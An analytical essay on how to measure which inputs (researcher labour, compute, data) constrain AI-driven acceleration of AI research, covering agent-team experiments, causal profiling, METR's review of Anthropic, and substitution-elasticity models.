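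The trial missed some of the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

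The bias can be large. Suppose every task takes ten hours without AI, and AI cuts half of the tasks to one hour but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 45% of a developer's time. If the developer withholds every task that AI speeds up, the trial measures a saving of zero.

Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and those who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. Higher pay might bring back some reluctant developers, but it wouldn't fix the time records. As AI improves, developers give up more by working without it, so this design gets worse as the effect it measures becomes more important.

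A newer design gives everyone AI and varies which model they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design kept participants from picking a convenient task and didn't require anyone to give up AI. However, the eight hours counted only active human work, so the result would barely reflect a shortage of machines that left people waiting. Like the earlier trials, the pilot estimates how much AI relieves a shortage of labour, but it can't show how much faster a laboratory would progress as a result.

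### Growing teams of agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents the same problem for a fixed period. His example is training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. At some population size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The experimenter could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see whether that population size changes.

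He warns that such an experiment has to distinguish crowding from ideas getting harder to find. If a hundred agents achieve only twice as much as ten, they may be duplicating work, or they may have used up the easy improvements sooner. One solution is to measure how long each population takes to reach the same score, since all of them then face the same problem. *ENPIRE* (2026) does something like this with robots and finds that adding agent-robot pairs greatly reduces the time needed to find a reliable way of doing a task. But each new agent brings its own robot, so the result can't show whether labour or equipment was scarce.

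*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to Trammell's proposal. The researchers gave up to 100 copies of a small open model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including writing faster code for chips and formalising a mathematical proof. An automatic scorer kept the best solution. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of ten that shared a forum. On four tasks, the researchers also tried single teams of up to 100.

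Scores stopped improving once teams grew large. A team of 100 agents scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks.

Wang and colleagues explain this with the statistics of repeated attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected best of N attempts is

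m + s × a(N)

where a(N) is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. The formula predicts a 13% advantage for the teams, and the measured advantage was 17%. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it has to rely on a higher average.

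This looks like Trammell's limit on parallel work, but the decline above 64 agents is weak evidence for where that limit lies. Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each large size. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also listed only new and unread posts, so a better forum might have prevented the decline. How agents coordinated clearly mattered. When a manager agent assigned all the work and the workers couldn't talk to each other, teams did worse than independent agents on all three tasks the researchers discuss, partly because workers had to wait for the manager.

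On the machine-learning task, extending a session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score by 0.7 points, from 52.0 to 52.7. Adding a second agent for the first six hours, at the same cost, raised it by 5.4 points. So for this model and task, working time was barely a constraint, while a second agent's ideas were valuable.

However, each agent had its own computing environment, so adding agents also added places to run code. In the two-by-two table, the experiment compares the first cell with the last. It measures the returns to expanding both together, but it doesn't measure what a laboratory would gain from running more agents on the same machines.

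### More chips or more thinking

Other studies change one input at a time. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the coding agent Codex repeated eight research projects on more powerful chips, three times each. Its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that the bottleneck is the agent's experiment design, not compute. This is plausible for Codex, because an agent that plans small experiments has little use for a faster chip, but a better researcher might have made good use of the same chips. Also, 24 runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the scores came from an automated reviewer that, according to the paper, is too generous to AI-written papers.

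*RSI Arena* (2026) shows why experimenters should assign the amount of compute at random. Ten AI agents each received up to 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) to train a model. GPU-hours used had a correlation of −0.21 with people's ratings of the models. One agent used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000 each. But the agents chose how much to use, and the weaker ones may have used more because they needed more attempts. With only ten agents, the true correlation could also be moderately positive.

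Agents also waste a lot of compute. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) found that only 52% of agents' GPU time went into work needed for the answer. Another 22% went into unnecessary work, and the chips sat idle for the remaining 26%. Without any waste, the same chips could do almost twice as much useful work. Telling agents to keep every chip busy did not solve the problem, but a combination of instructions and ordinary software removed over 80% of the extra time. An apparent shortage of chips may therefore be partly due to agents using them inefficiently.

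In *TasteVal* (2026), an AI researcher chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. Each run has a budget of 40 GPU-hours. An experimenter could vary how much thinking the researcher does, first with 40 GPU-hours and then with 400. The comparison would show whether extra thinking becomes more valuable when chips are plentiful, an interaction that determines σ.

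The value of extra thinking can depend on how the agent organises its work. *PrimeScientist* (2026) compares two research methods with budgets from 250,000 to one million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. On one database task, the method that scored lower on the smallest budget gained more when the budget was quadrupled. Its score rose from 0.42 to 0.57, a marginal effect of 0.22, while the other method's score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, a marginal effect of 0.03.

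An experimenter can vary the supply of ideas. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 19 successive improvements to NanoGPT's training speed. Some agents receive no hint, while others receive pseudocode, a description or a short paper explaining the improvement. If a description were enough for success, the constraint would be ideas. Models from early 2025 often failed even with detailed hints, which suggests that they were limited by their ability to carry ideas out. Repeating the experiment with current models would show whether that constraint has eased.

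None of these studies runs all four groups of the factorial design, although doing so would cost little for an AI company. In *AlphaLab* (2026), a campaign of experiments on speeding up language-model training used about $150 of tokens. Renting the chips for a campaign would have added roughly $100 to $600. At those prices, running eight campaigns in each of the four groups would cost between about $44,000 and $132,000 if the higher levels of labour and compute were ten times the lower ones. *RSIGym* (2026) already provides some of the software needed, because it lets an experimenter change an agent's total budget while keeping the task fixed. That budget covers data, training and evaluation together, so a full factorial design would need separate limits for each.

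### Slowing everything else

Programmers face a similar problem when they try to speed up a program. Ordinary profiling tools measure how long each part runs, but a long-running part may not delay the program if another part running at the same time takes even longer. The programmer could test this by speeding the part up, but would first have to find a way to do so.

In 2015, the computer scientists Charlie Curtsinger and Emery Berger introduced a way round this, called causal profiling. Their tool, Coz, picks one part of a program and briefly pauses everything else whenever that part runs. It then subtracts the pauses from the total running time. This makes the chosen part faster relative to the rest of the program, so the result shows what really speeding up that part would achieve. Using Coz, they made the database program SQLite 25% faster and some other programs up to 68% faster.

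Suppose a research project needs 20 days of coding and 30 days of data preparation, which happen at the same time, followed by 50 days of experiments. It takes 80 days. To find out how cutting coding time by 25% would affect the project, the manager pauses the data team for a total of five days while the coders work. The data are ready on day 35 and the project ends on day 85. Subtracting the five days leaves 80, so faster coding would not shorten the project. To test data preparation, the manager instead pauses the coders for a total of 7.5 days while the data team works. The coders still finish before the data team, and the project ends on day 80. Subtracting the pauses gives 72.5 days, which is how long the project would take if data preparation took 25% less time.

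Controlled experiments would be much harder to run on a laboratory than on a program. A research project happens only once, whereas a program can run thousands of times under the same conditions. Coders who have to stop typing keep thinking, and they may start on something else. Few companies would halt most of their staff for a week while competitors kept working.

With AI agents, most of these difficulties disappear. An experimenter can suspend an agent between steps, then restart the same project from a saved copy and pause a different part. Pakhomov and colleagues built a simulated chip that replays recorded training runs, and used it to run hundreds of experiments without real chips. A similar simulator could make repeated causal profiling of an automated laboratory practical, at least for projects whose experiments had already been recorded.

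For human teams, a laboratory could instead delay one activity slightly and at random, such as by holding some GPU jobs back for a few hours or starting some reviews a day late. If projects with late reviews finish no later than the others, review probably isn't the constraint. Computing clusters already cause such delays. In *RSI Arena*, the cluster interrupted 12% of the agents' GPU jobs to free up machines. If a laboratory chose which jobs to interrupt at random, it could measure how much each lost hour slows a project.

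Delaying an input measures the harm from losing it, which can differ from the benefit of gaining more. Reviewers with some spare capacity can work a little more slowly without holding anyone up, and making them faster brings no benefit, but they would become a bottleneck at half their usual speed. Even full causal profiling only estimates the effect of speeding up one part of the present process, so it can't show how a laboratory with a thousand times the labour would reorganise itself.

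METR (2026) describes a two-day game that directly simulated a speed-up. Participants worked as if they had agents with 17 times the time horizon of the models of February 2026. Most estimated that they would get three to five times as much done as with those models. They found that the imagined agents carried out ideas as soon as someone proposed them, which left no time to develop the ideas first. This suggests that developing ideas would be the next constraint. However, the gains were participants' guesses, and METR warns that optimism may have inflated them.

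### Short tasks and frontier research

Agents can now do well on the tasks that make these experiments easy to run. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its strong result on a version of the NanoGPT task. But METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Owen (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

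*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gives a better idea of what short tasks leave out. It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may favour their own approach. Still, the result suggests that the agents are probably limited by weak research taste, which tasks with a clear score hardly test.

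In a scored task, the experimenter has already chosen the question, and a program checks the answer in minutes. Such a task therefore can't show that research taste or checking is the main constraint, even if one of them is in a laboratory. Experiments are also far shorter than frontier training runs, which can last for months. In *AutoScientists* (2026), each experiment trains a small language model for five minutes on a single chip. A method that works best at that scale may not work at a larger one, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) acknowledges about its own results.

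A task can also become too easy to show which input is the constraint. On the machine-learning task in Wang and colleagues' study, both teams of 50 reached the maximum score, so no extra input could have improved their result. An analyst might wrongly conclude from this that neither labour nor compute was a constraint. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

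Scored tasks represent part of frontier research fairly well. Laboratories need faster code for their chips and cheaper training runs, and they can check both quickly. For that kind of work, agent experiments can estimate the marginal effects of labour and compute and show how many agents can usefully work together. These experiments are a poor basis for judging whether compute or research taste matters more in the search for new model designs.

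Running the factorial design with experiments of increasing size would help relate results from small tasks to frontier scale. If labour replaced compute easily in five-minute experiments but not in day-long ones, σ would be falling with scale, and estimates from small tasks would overstate the likelihood of a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing a method at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could complete the series.

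Those companies could reduce the cost by randomising decisions that they have to make anyway. When a new data centre opens, for example, a company could draw lots to decide which research teams get the extra chips first, then compare their progress with that of the teams still waiting. If teams share their discoveries, those still waiting would benefit from experiments run on the new chips, and the comparison would underestimate the value of compute unless the company also recorded which team's experiments led to each improvement.

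## Measurements inside AI companies

A company that is unwilling to assign chips at random still has records of how many researchers it employs, how much computing power their experiments use and how each new model scores. Outsiders saw little of this data until the second half of 2026, when Anthropic opened many of its records to METR.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for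 data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

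In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in early 2026 and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that, although researchers described "signs of life", AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so that work still depends on people.

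*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's public conclusion on constraints as finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even if this forecast is right, some inputs could still limit the pace of progress. Research compute, for example, could have the largest marginal effect of any input at Anthropic and still not count as a bottleneck in this sense, as long as the company can keep buying more. The forecast would not hold under a cap on chips.

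Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The redacted material is the most direct evidence yet collected about constraints inside an AI company, and includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since a rival that knew what the leader was short of would know where to spend its own money.

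In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

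### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

The index measures what comes out of the research process. To learn anything about constraints from it, an analyst has to compare it with what went in. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, tried to work out how much AI must be speeding up researchers for overall progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

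1. Capabilities depend on software and training compute together. If training compute grows as before, software progress has to more than double. Let s be software's share of normal progress. Software then has to improve (1 + s)/s times as fast, which is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to 2–3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
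2. Software progress depends on labour and research compute. If they matter equally and σ is 1, the pace rises with the square root of labour. A pace of 2–3 times normal therefore takes 4–9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary uplift is perhaps 10.

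She means a serial uplift, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

The last step has the weakest support. Suppose software normally becomes three times as efficient each year, but has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. It is then 2.3 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If returns to research are 3, maintaining that pace takes 1.3 times as much research effort as at the start, and the necessary labour uplift is 11. If returns are 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median for fixed hardware, the necessary uplift is 25. Cotra's figure of 10 is plausible, but towards the low end if the acceleration has lasted half a year.

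The assumption that σ is 1 matters even more. With ρ = −0.4, close to the manufacturing estimate, the same calculation gives a labour uplift of about 35 with returns of 3, and about 1,500 with returns of 1.2. Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift that large. So if progress has doubled, either labour and research compute are weaker complements than this value of ρ implies, or research compute has also been growing faster than before.

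Anthropic's staff, asked informally, say internal models give them about a 12-fold uplift. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure. The match gives her figure some support because the two numbers come from different sources. However, her method could have produced anything from 4 to 25 on reasonable assumptions, and staff estimates of their own speed have a poor record. Anthropic's earlier survey, in March 2026, found a median of 4-fold. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the company had not said what the question was or how long people had spent answering it.

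If the uplift were known accurately, researchers could run the calculation in reverse to estimate labour's marginal effect. Under the assumptions above, a true uplift of 12 would put that effect between 0.48 and 0.65, so labour and research compute would matter about equally. If staff overstate their uplift threefold and the true figure is 4, the effect would be between 0.86 and 1.16. Values that high are hard to believe for labour alone and would suggest that something else had also sped up.

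### How much of the credit belongs to research compute

Tadepalli thinks that research compute sped up too, since METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. To work out how much more of it Anthropic would have given its faster researchers, he uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by U and the price of compute stays the same, the cheapest response is to multiply research compute by U too. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of U^0.55 × U^0.45 = U. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of that gain and compute 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR credits to AI in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with 20% left for other causes.

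Research compute can help explain a change in the pace of progress only if it has risen above its earlier trend. Steady growth in chips helps sustain the old pace as ideas get harder to find.

Some of METR's interviews fit his account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." Another researcher describes trying ten ideas at once to see which work, an approach that uses more chips.

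The doubtful assumption is that compute has a constant price, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. Companies have to buy extra research compute or take it from training runs or paying customers, and each additional unit costs more. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of its use.

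A simple version of his model nearly reproduces that threshold. It assumes that each unit of software progress is worth the same to the company, and that the company buys research compute until the next unit of compute costs more than it brings in. If the marginal cost of research compute K is proportional to K^η, a labour uplift of U multiplies research compute by U^(0.55/(0.55 + η)). The table shows the result for a fourfold labour uplift.

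| Rise in marginal cost with each doubling of compute | Increase in research compute | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.2 times | 2.6 times | 64% | 51% |
| 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |

The last column keeps the 20% for other causes. A cost increase of only 15% per doubling is enough to overturn the claim that AI's share is below half. But AI's share of the whole acceleration stays below 80% throughout this range, so METR's figure looks too high if it was meant to exclude the effect of additional experiments.

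Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute on customers in the first half of 2026, so cutting them off entirely would have increased its R&D compute by at most half. Diverting compute from final training runs would probably have added little more, since those runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Raising research compute to four times its trend would have required many new chips quickly. Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year, but it was already buying fast before its researchers sped up. Research compute at 1.5 to 2 times its trend is therefore more plausible than 4 times, and would put AI's share of the whole at around 60%.

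Tadepalli's answer to the objection that companies move compute slowly is less convincing than his main argument. He would be "shocked" if leading laboratories did not review their compute allocation every month, and he calculates that AI gets 80% only if, after a full year, Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment. Managers can move chips between teams within a month, but this does not add any chips, and his argument requires a larger total for research.

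His point about complements is stronger. If σ is below 1, extra labour makes each chip more valuable than the formula implies, so the company will pay more for that labour. Barlark reports that AI's share then stays under 75% even if the marginal cost quadruples with each doubling.

Someone defending METR could instead give labour a larger exponent. With a constant price, AI's share of the joint effect equals that exponent, so the exponent would have to be 0.8 for AI to get 80%. Budget shares are an imperfect guide to the exponent, but they don't make one that high look likely, since compute takes at least 59% of Anthropic's combined R&D spending on compute and staff.

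Tadepalli himself suggests a reading on which both sides are right. METR may have credited AI with the extra compute because nobody would have wanted that compute without AI. If a fourfold labour uplift is matched by four times the research compute, software progress is 4 times as fast. It would be 2.1 times as fast with the uplift alone and 1.9 times as fast with the compute alone. If AI is the reason the company bought the extra chips, AI caused the whole increase from 1 to 4. But a rule that removed those chips would still cut the pace from 4 to 2.1.

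The effect of removing an input is the more useful measure for identifying which constraint matters most, and "80% due to AI" does not provide it. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours regulations that restrict research compute. This conclusion still follows if AI's share is 60%, as long as compute was responsible for a substantial part of the rest.

His account also requires a much smaller labour uplift than Cotra's. If research compute grew in proportion to labour, the pace that required an uplift of 11 to 25 in the calculation above would need only 3.3 to 5. Accurately measuring how much faster researchers work would therefore help show how much the extra compute contributed.

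### Eight times the code

Code is easier to count than research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026) tries to infer from this figure how much faster researchers work overall. The note gives his own view, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

He treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If σ between the two is 1 and AI helps only with code, the researcher uplift is

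U = 8^0.5 = 2.83

One might expect this to collapse if code and other work are complements, but it barely changes. When AI makes coding cheaper, researchers move their time to whatever holds them up, so the amount of code they choose to write already reflects how useful it is. If g is the speed-up in coding per hour and M the increase in code output, then

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

and fixing M at 8 leaves little room for U to move.

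| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The top row describes a strict bottleneck, where each piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. This is the case that Amdahl's law assumes. Even instant coding would then free only half of a researcher's time. That could at most double the other work, so the researcher would need at most twice as much code as before. Anthropic's contributors wrote eight times as much, which Kwa takes as evidence against a strict bottleneck. He thinks σ is at least 0.5, because lower values mean that people hardly code any more or that AI has sped up coding by an implausible amount.

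A sceptic can instead start by assuming that thinking is a strict bottleneck, and conclude that most of the new code is useless and the uplift is at most 2. Kwa's data can't rule this out, because the inference drawn from it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and that researchers spend their time where it helps most.

Both assumptions are doubtful. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. If the true figure is 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, real output has risen 4.4-fold rather than 8-fold. He then estimates the uplift at 1.84 to 2.08, using a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code. Some of the new code is also for things nobody would have built by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a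 complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check. Some researchers may also write too much code with AI because it is fun.

The effects of these problems multiply. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains after correcting for that is for work of little value, real output is 2.7 times the old level and the uplift is about 1.6. If the code is twice as wordy instead, real output has only doubled, and a strict bottleneck is possible again.

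Kwa argues that wordiness can't explain most of the growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and that figure later rose to 5.8 and then 8. The argument is good, but it doesn't rule out growth from trivial projects, which probably multiply as coding gets easier. His central estimate of 2.5 seems reasonable for coding agents alone, as a guess in the upper middle of the plausible range.

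It is far from Cotra's 10. Timing explains some of the gap, since the code figures are for April to June and hers is for October or November. AI also helps with parts of research other than coding. But even if code output had doubled again by the autumn, to 16 times the old level, an uplift of 11 with σ = 1 would require AI to multiply researchers' other work by about 7.6. Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". An uplift of 3.3 to 5, the range consistent with Tadepalli's account, would require a much smaller increase in that other work. Code output is therefore modest evidence that research compute grew too, or that METR's 1.9 is too high. At METR's lower estimate of 1.4, a labour uplift of 3 to 4 would be enough without extra compute.

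Data from Anthropic on the share of time its researchers now spend coding would improve Kwa's estimate more than any further modelling. If they still spend half their time coding, σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work, is about 1. If the share has fallen to 17%, σ is about 0.5, and the work that AI speeds up least is limiting research.

### Measures that would locate the constraint

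In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track this and several other metrics. They want to know how far automation has gone and whether people can still oversee it, but four of their metrics would also help identify bottlenecks: how researchers divide their time, how compute is distributed among uses, how many researchers there are, and how much of R&D spending goes to capital. They consider the last three relatively easy for companies to collect. Time allocation takes more effort, and they suggest that outside groups build time-tracking software for it.

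They also warn that no single metric is enough. A rising capital share, for instance, could mean that chips are replacing people, or that each researcher needs more chips to be useful. Measuring headcount and the split of compute between experiments and AI agents as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

To find out which input is short, a company would also need to record where work waits.

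| Measure | Sign of a constraint | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time for chips | Experiments queue and researchers have nothing as useful to do meanwhile | People submit speculative jobs because they expect a queue |
| Idle chips | Much idle time suggests that ideas or engineering are short, not compute | Faults and reservations also leave chips idle |
| Experiments designed but never run | A long list of promising ones points to compute | Cheap ideas lengthen the list without improving it |
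| Time spent in each research stage | The stage that delays finished projects | A long stage may overlap with a longer one |
| Finished work awaiting review | A growing pile points to checking | Reviewers may rightly ignore trivial work |

A small shortage of capacity can cause long waits. In the simplest queueing model, with one machine and jobs that arrive at random, if the machine is busy 95% of the time, the average job waits 19 times as long as it takes to run. Making the machine 5% faster roughly halves the wait. Even eliminating the queue may do little for research if people had other experiments to analyse while they waited.

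Tracking whole projects would be more informative than tracking machines. A company could log every project from the first proposal to the decision to use the result, recording what the project is waiting for at each moment. If a typical project spends 30% of its time waiting for chips, halving those waits would shorten it by at most 15%, and by less if other steps slow down. The log would leave out ideas that researchers never proposed because they knew they wouldn't get the chips. To measure that effect, the company would have to compare teams with different chip allocations, preferably assigned at random.

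AI companies publish very few of their internal measurements. Anthropic has disclosed the most. It proposes three measurements and gives its own figures for them: how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates compute. Only compute allocation bears directly on a shortage, and it doesn't show what the company would have achieved with more chips. Alphabet has said that AI generates half of Google's new code. MiniMax and Z.ai disclose R&D spending in their stock-market filings. Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI divides its compute comes from press reports.

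Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive metrics, including compute distribution and capital share, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the constraint, since one company may be short of chips while another is short of good researchers. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor metrics like its own three. This would be a better way to find a constraint than industry totals, if the evaluators get the project logs and may publish their findings. METR's assessment is a mixed precedent, because partway through it Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company split its compute between capabilities and safety.

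## Why a constraint is hard to measure before it binds

Complete records of a laboratory's work could show what limits it today. They would show much less about what will limit it once it has ten times the cognitive labour, because an input with spare capacity has no visible effect on the laboratory's results.

### Shadow prices

The same problem appears in linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources. Each resource has a shadow price, which is how much the best achievable result would improve with one more unit of it. A resource that the best plan doesn't use up has a shadow price of zero.

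Suppose a laboratory has 100 chip-days and 80 researcher-days a month. A large experiment takes two chip-days and one researcher-day and is worth 3 points of progress. A small one takes one chip-day and one researcher-day and is worth 2 points. Large experiments also need special data, and the laboratory has enough for 40 of them.

The best plan is 20 large experiments and 60 small ones, worth 180 points. One more chip-day would let the laboratory replace a small experiment with a large one and reach 181, so a chip-day has a shadow price of 1 point. A researcher-day also has a shadow price of 1 point. More data would add nothing, because the laboratory uses only half of what it has.

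Each added chip-day brings one more point until the laboratory has 120 chip-days. The best plan is then 40 large and 40 small experiments, which uses up the data. After that, another chip-day adds nothing unless the laboratory also gets data for one more large experiment, in which case the two together add one point. The shadow price of a chip-day is exactly 1 at both 101 and 119 chip-days, so it can't be used to tell that the data are about to run out.

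In real AI research, nobody knows how many large experiments the data can support. A manager who knew the number was 40 could anticipate the limit. Suppose the pace of progress is the smallest of three limits: labour can support a pace of 1, compute 3 and data 5. Adding 10% more labour would raise the pace from 1 to 1.1, while adding compute or data would not change it.

In a second hypothetical laboratory, compute can support 5 and data 3. Until labour reaches 3, both laboratories have the same history and respond in the same way to extra labour, compute or data. Both then stop speeding up, and the managers can't tell which laboratory they are in until they add compute or data and see which one helps.

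### How gradual shortages give a warning

In reality, one input can usually replace another to some extent, so shortages develop gradually. A three-input version of the constant-elasticity formula describes this:

Y = (L^ρ + C^ρ + D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L, C and D are the paces that labour, compute and data could each support if the other two were unlimited. In the table, C stays at 3 and D at 5 while L grows. Each cell lists the marginal effect of compute, then that of data.

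| Labour, L | Smallest of the three | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.01 and 0.002 | 0.22 and 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 0.16 and 0.02 | 0.32 and 0.19 |
| 4 | 1 and 0 | 0.69 and 0.09 | 0.43 and 0.26 |
| 10 | 1 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.11 | 0.53 and 0.32 |

The lower σ is, the more severe the coming bottleneck will be and the harder it is to detect early. With σ = 0.5, doubling compute would raise the pace by 12% even while labour is the main constraint, so an analyst could see from the start that compute will matter more than data. With σ = 0.2, doubling compute would raise the pace by only 0.3%, which no laboratory could detect.

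### Extrapolation, adaptation and secrecy

Even when a shortage develops gradually, its eventual severity has to be extrapolated. In Davidson's two-input formula, mild and severe compute bottlenecks produce similar rates of progress until labour has grown more than tenfold, and METR's plausible range for the current speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, is far too wide to tell them apart. The predictions differ clearly only when labour reaches about a hundred times today's level, and by then a software intelligence explosion would already be well under way.

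The formula may not hold that far out. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the strength of each link in the loop can change as inputs become scarce, so acceleration that sustains itself today may not do so later.

Companies also work around shortages before they slow progress. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and mentions guesses that they also use about 20% of their compute to produce data. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the data-generation industry at $10 billion and describes how AI agents could speed it up, for example by interviewing the human experts who design training tasks. If these efforts succeed, data won't appear to limit progress, even though companies are spending heavily to prevent a shortage. A company that replaces human examples with synthetic ones also needs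 more chips, so a shortage of data can look like a shortage of compute.

Secrecy also makes constraints harder to measure from outside AI companies. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues for publishing the relevant data, most of which those companies hold. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms improve inside laboratories, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how R&D spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI.

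Publishing more data would help, but it wouldn't settle every dispute. METR saw the data that Anthropic redacted and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers were also quite uncertain how to interpret it.

### The data argument

Several people think they already know what the next limit will be. In a July 2026 article in Transformer, Tom Reed argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even an AI that could learn from far fewer examples would still lack the examples it needed to learn these skills.

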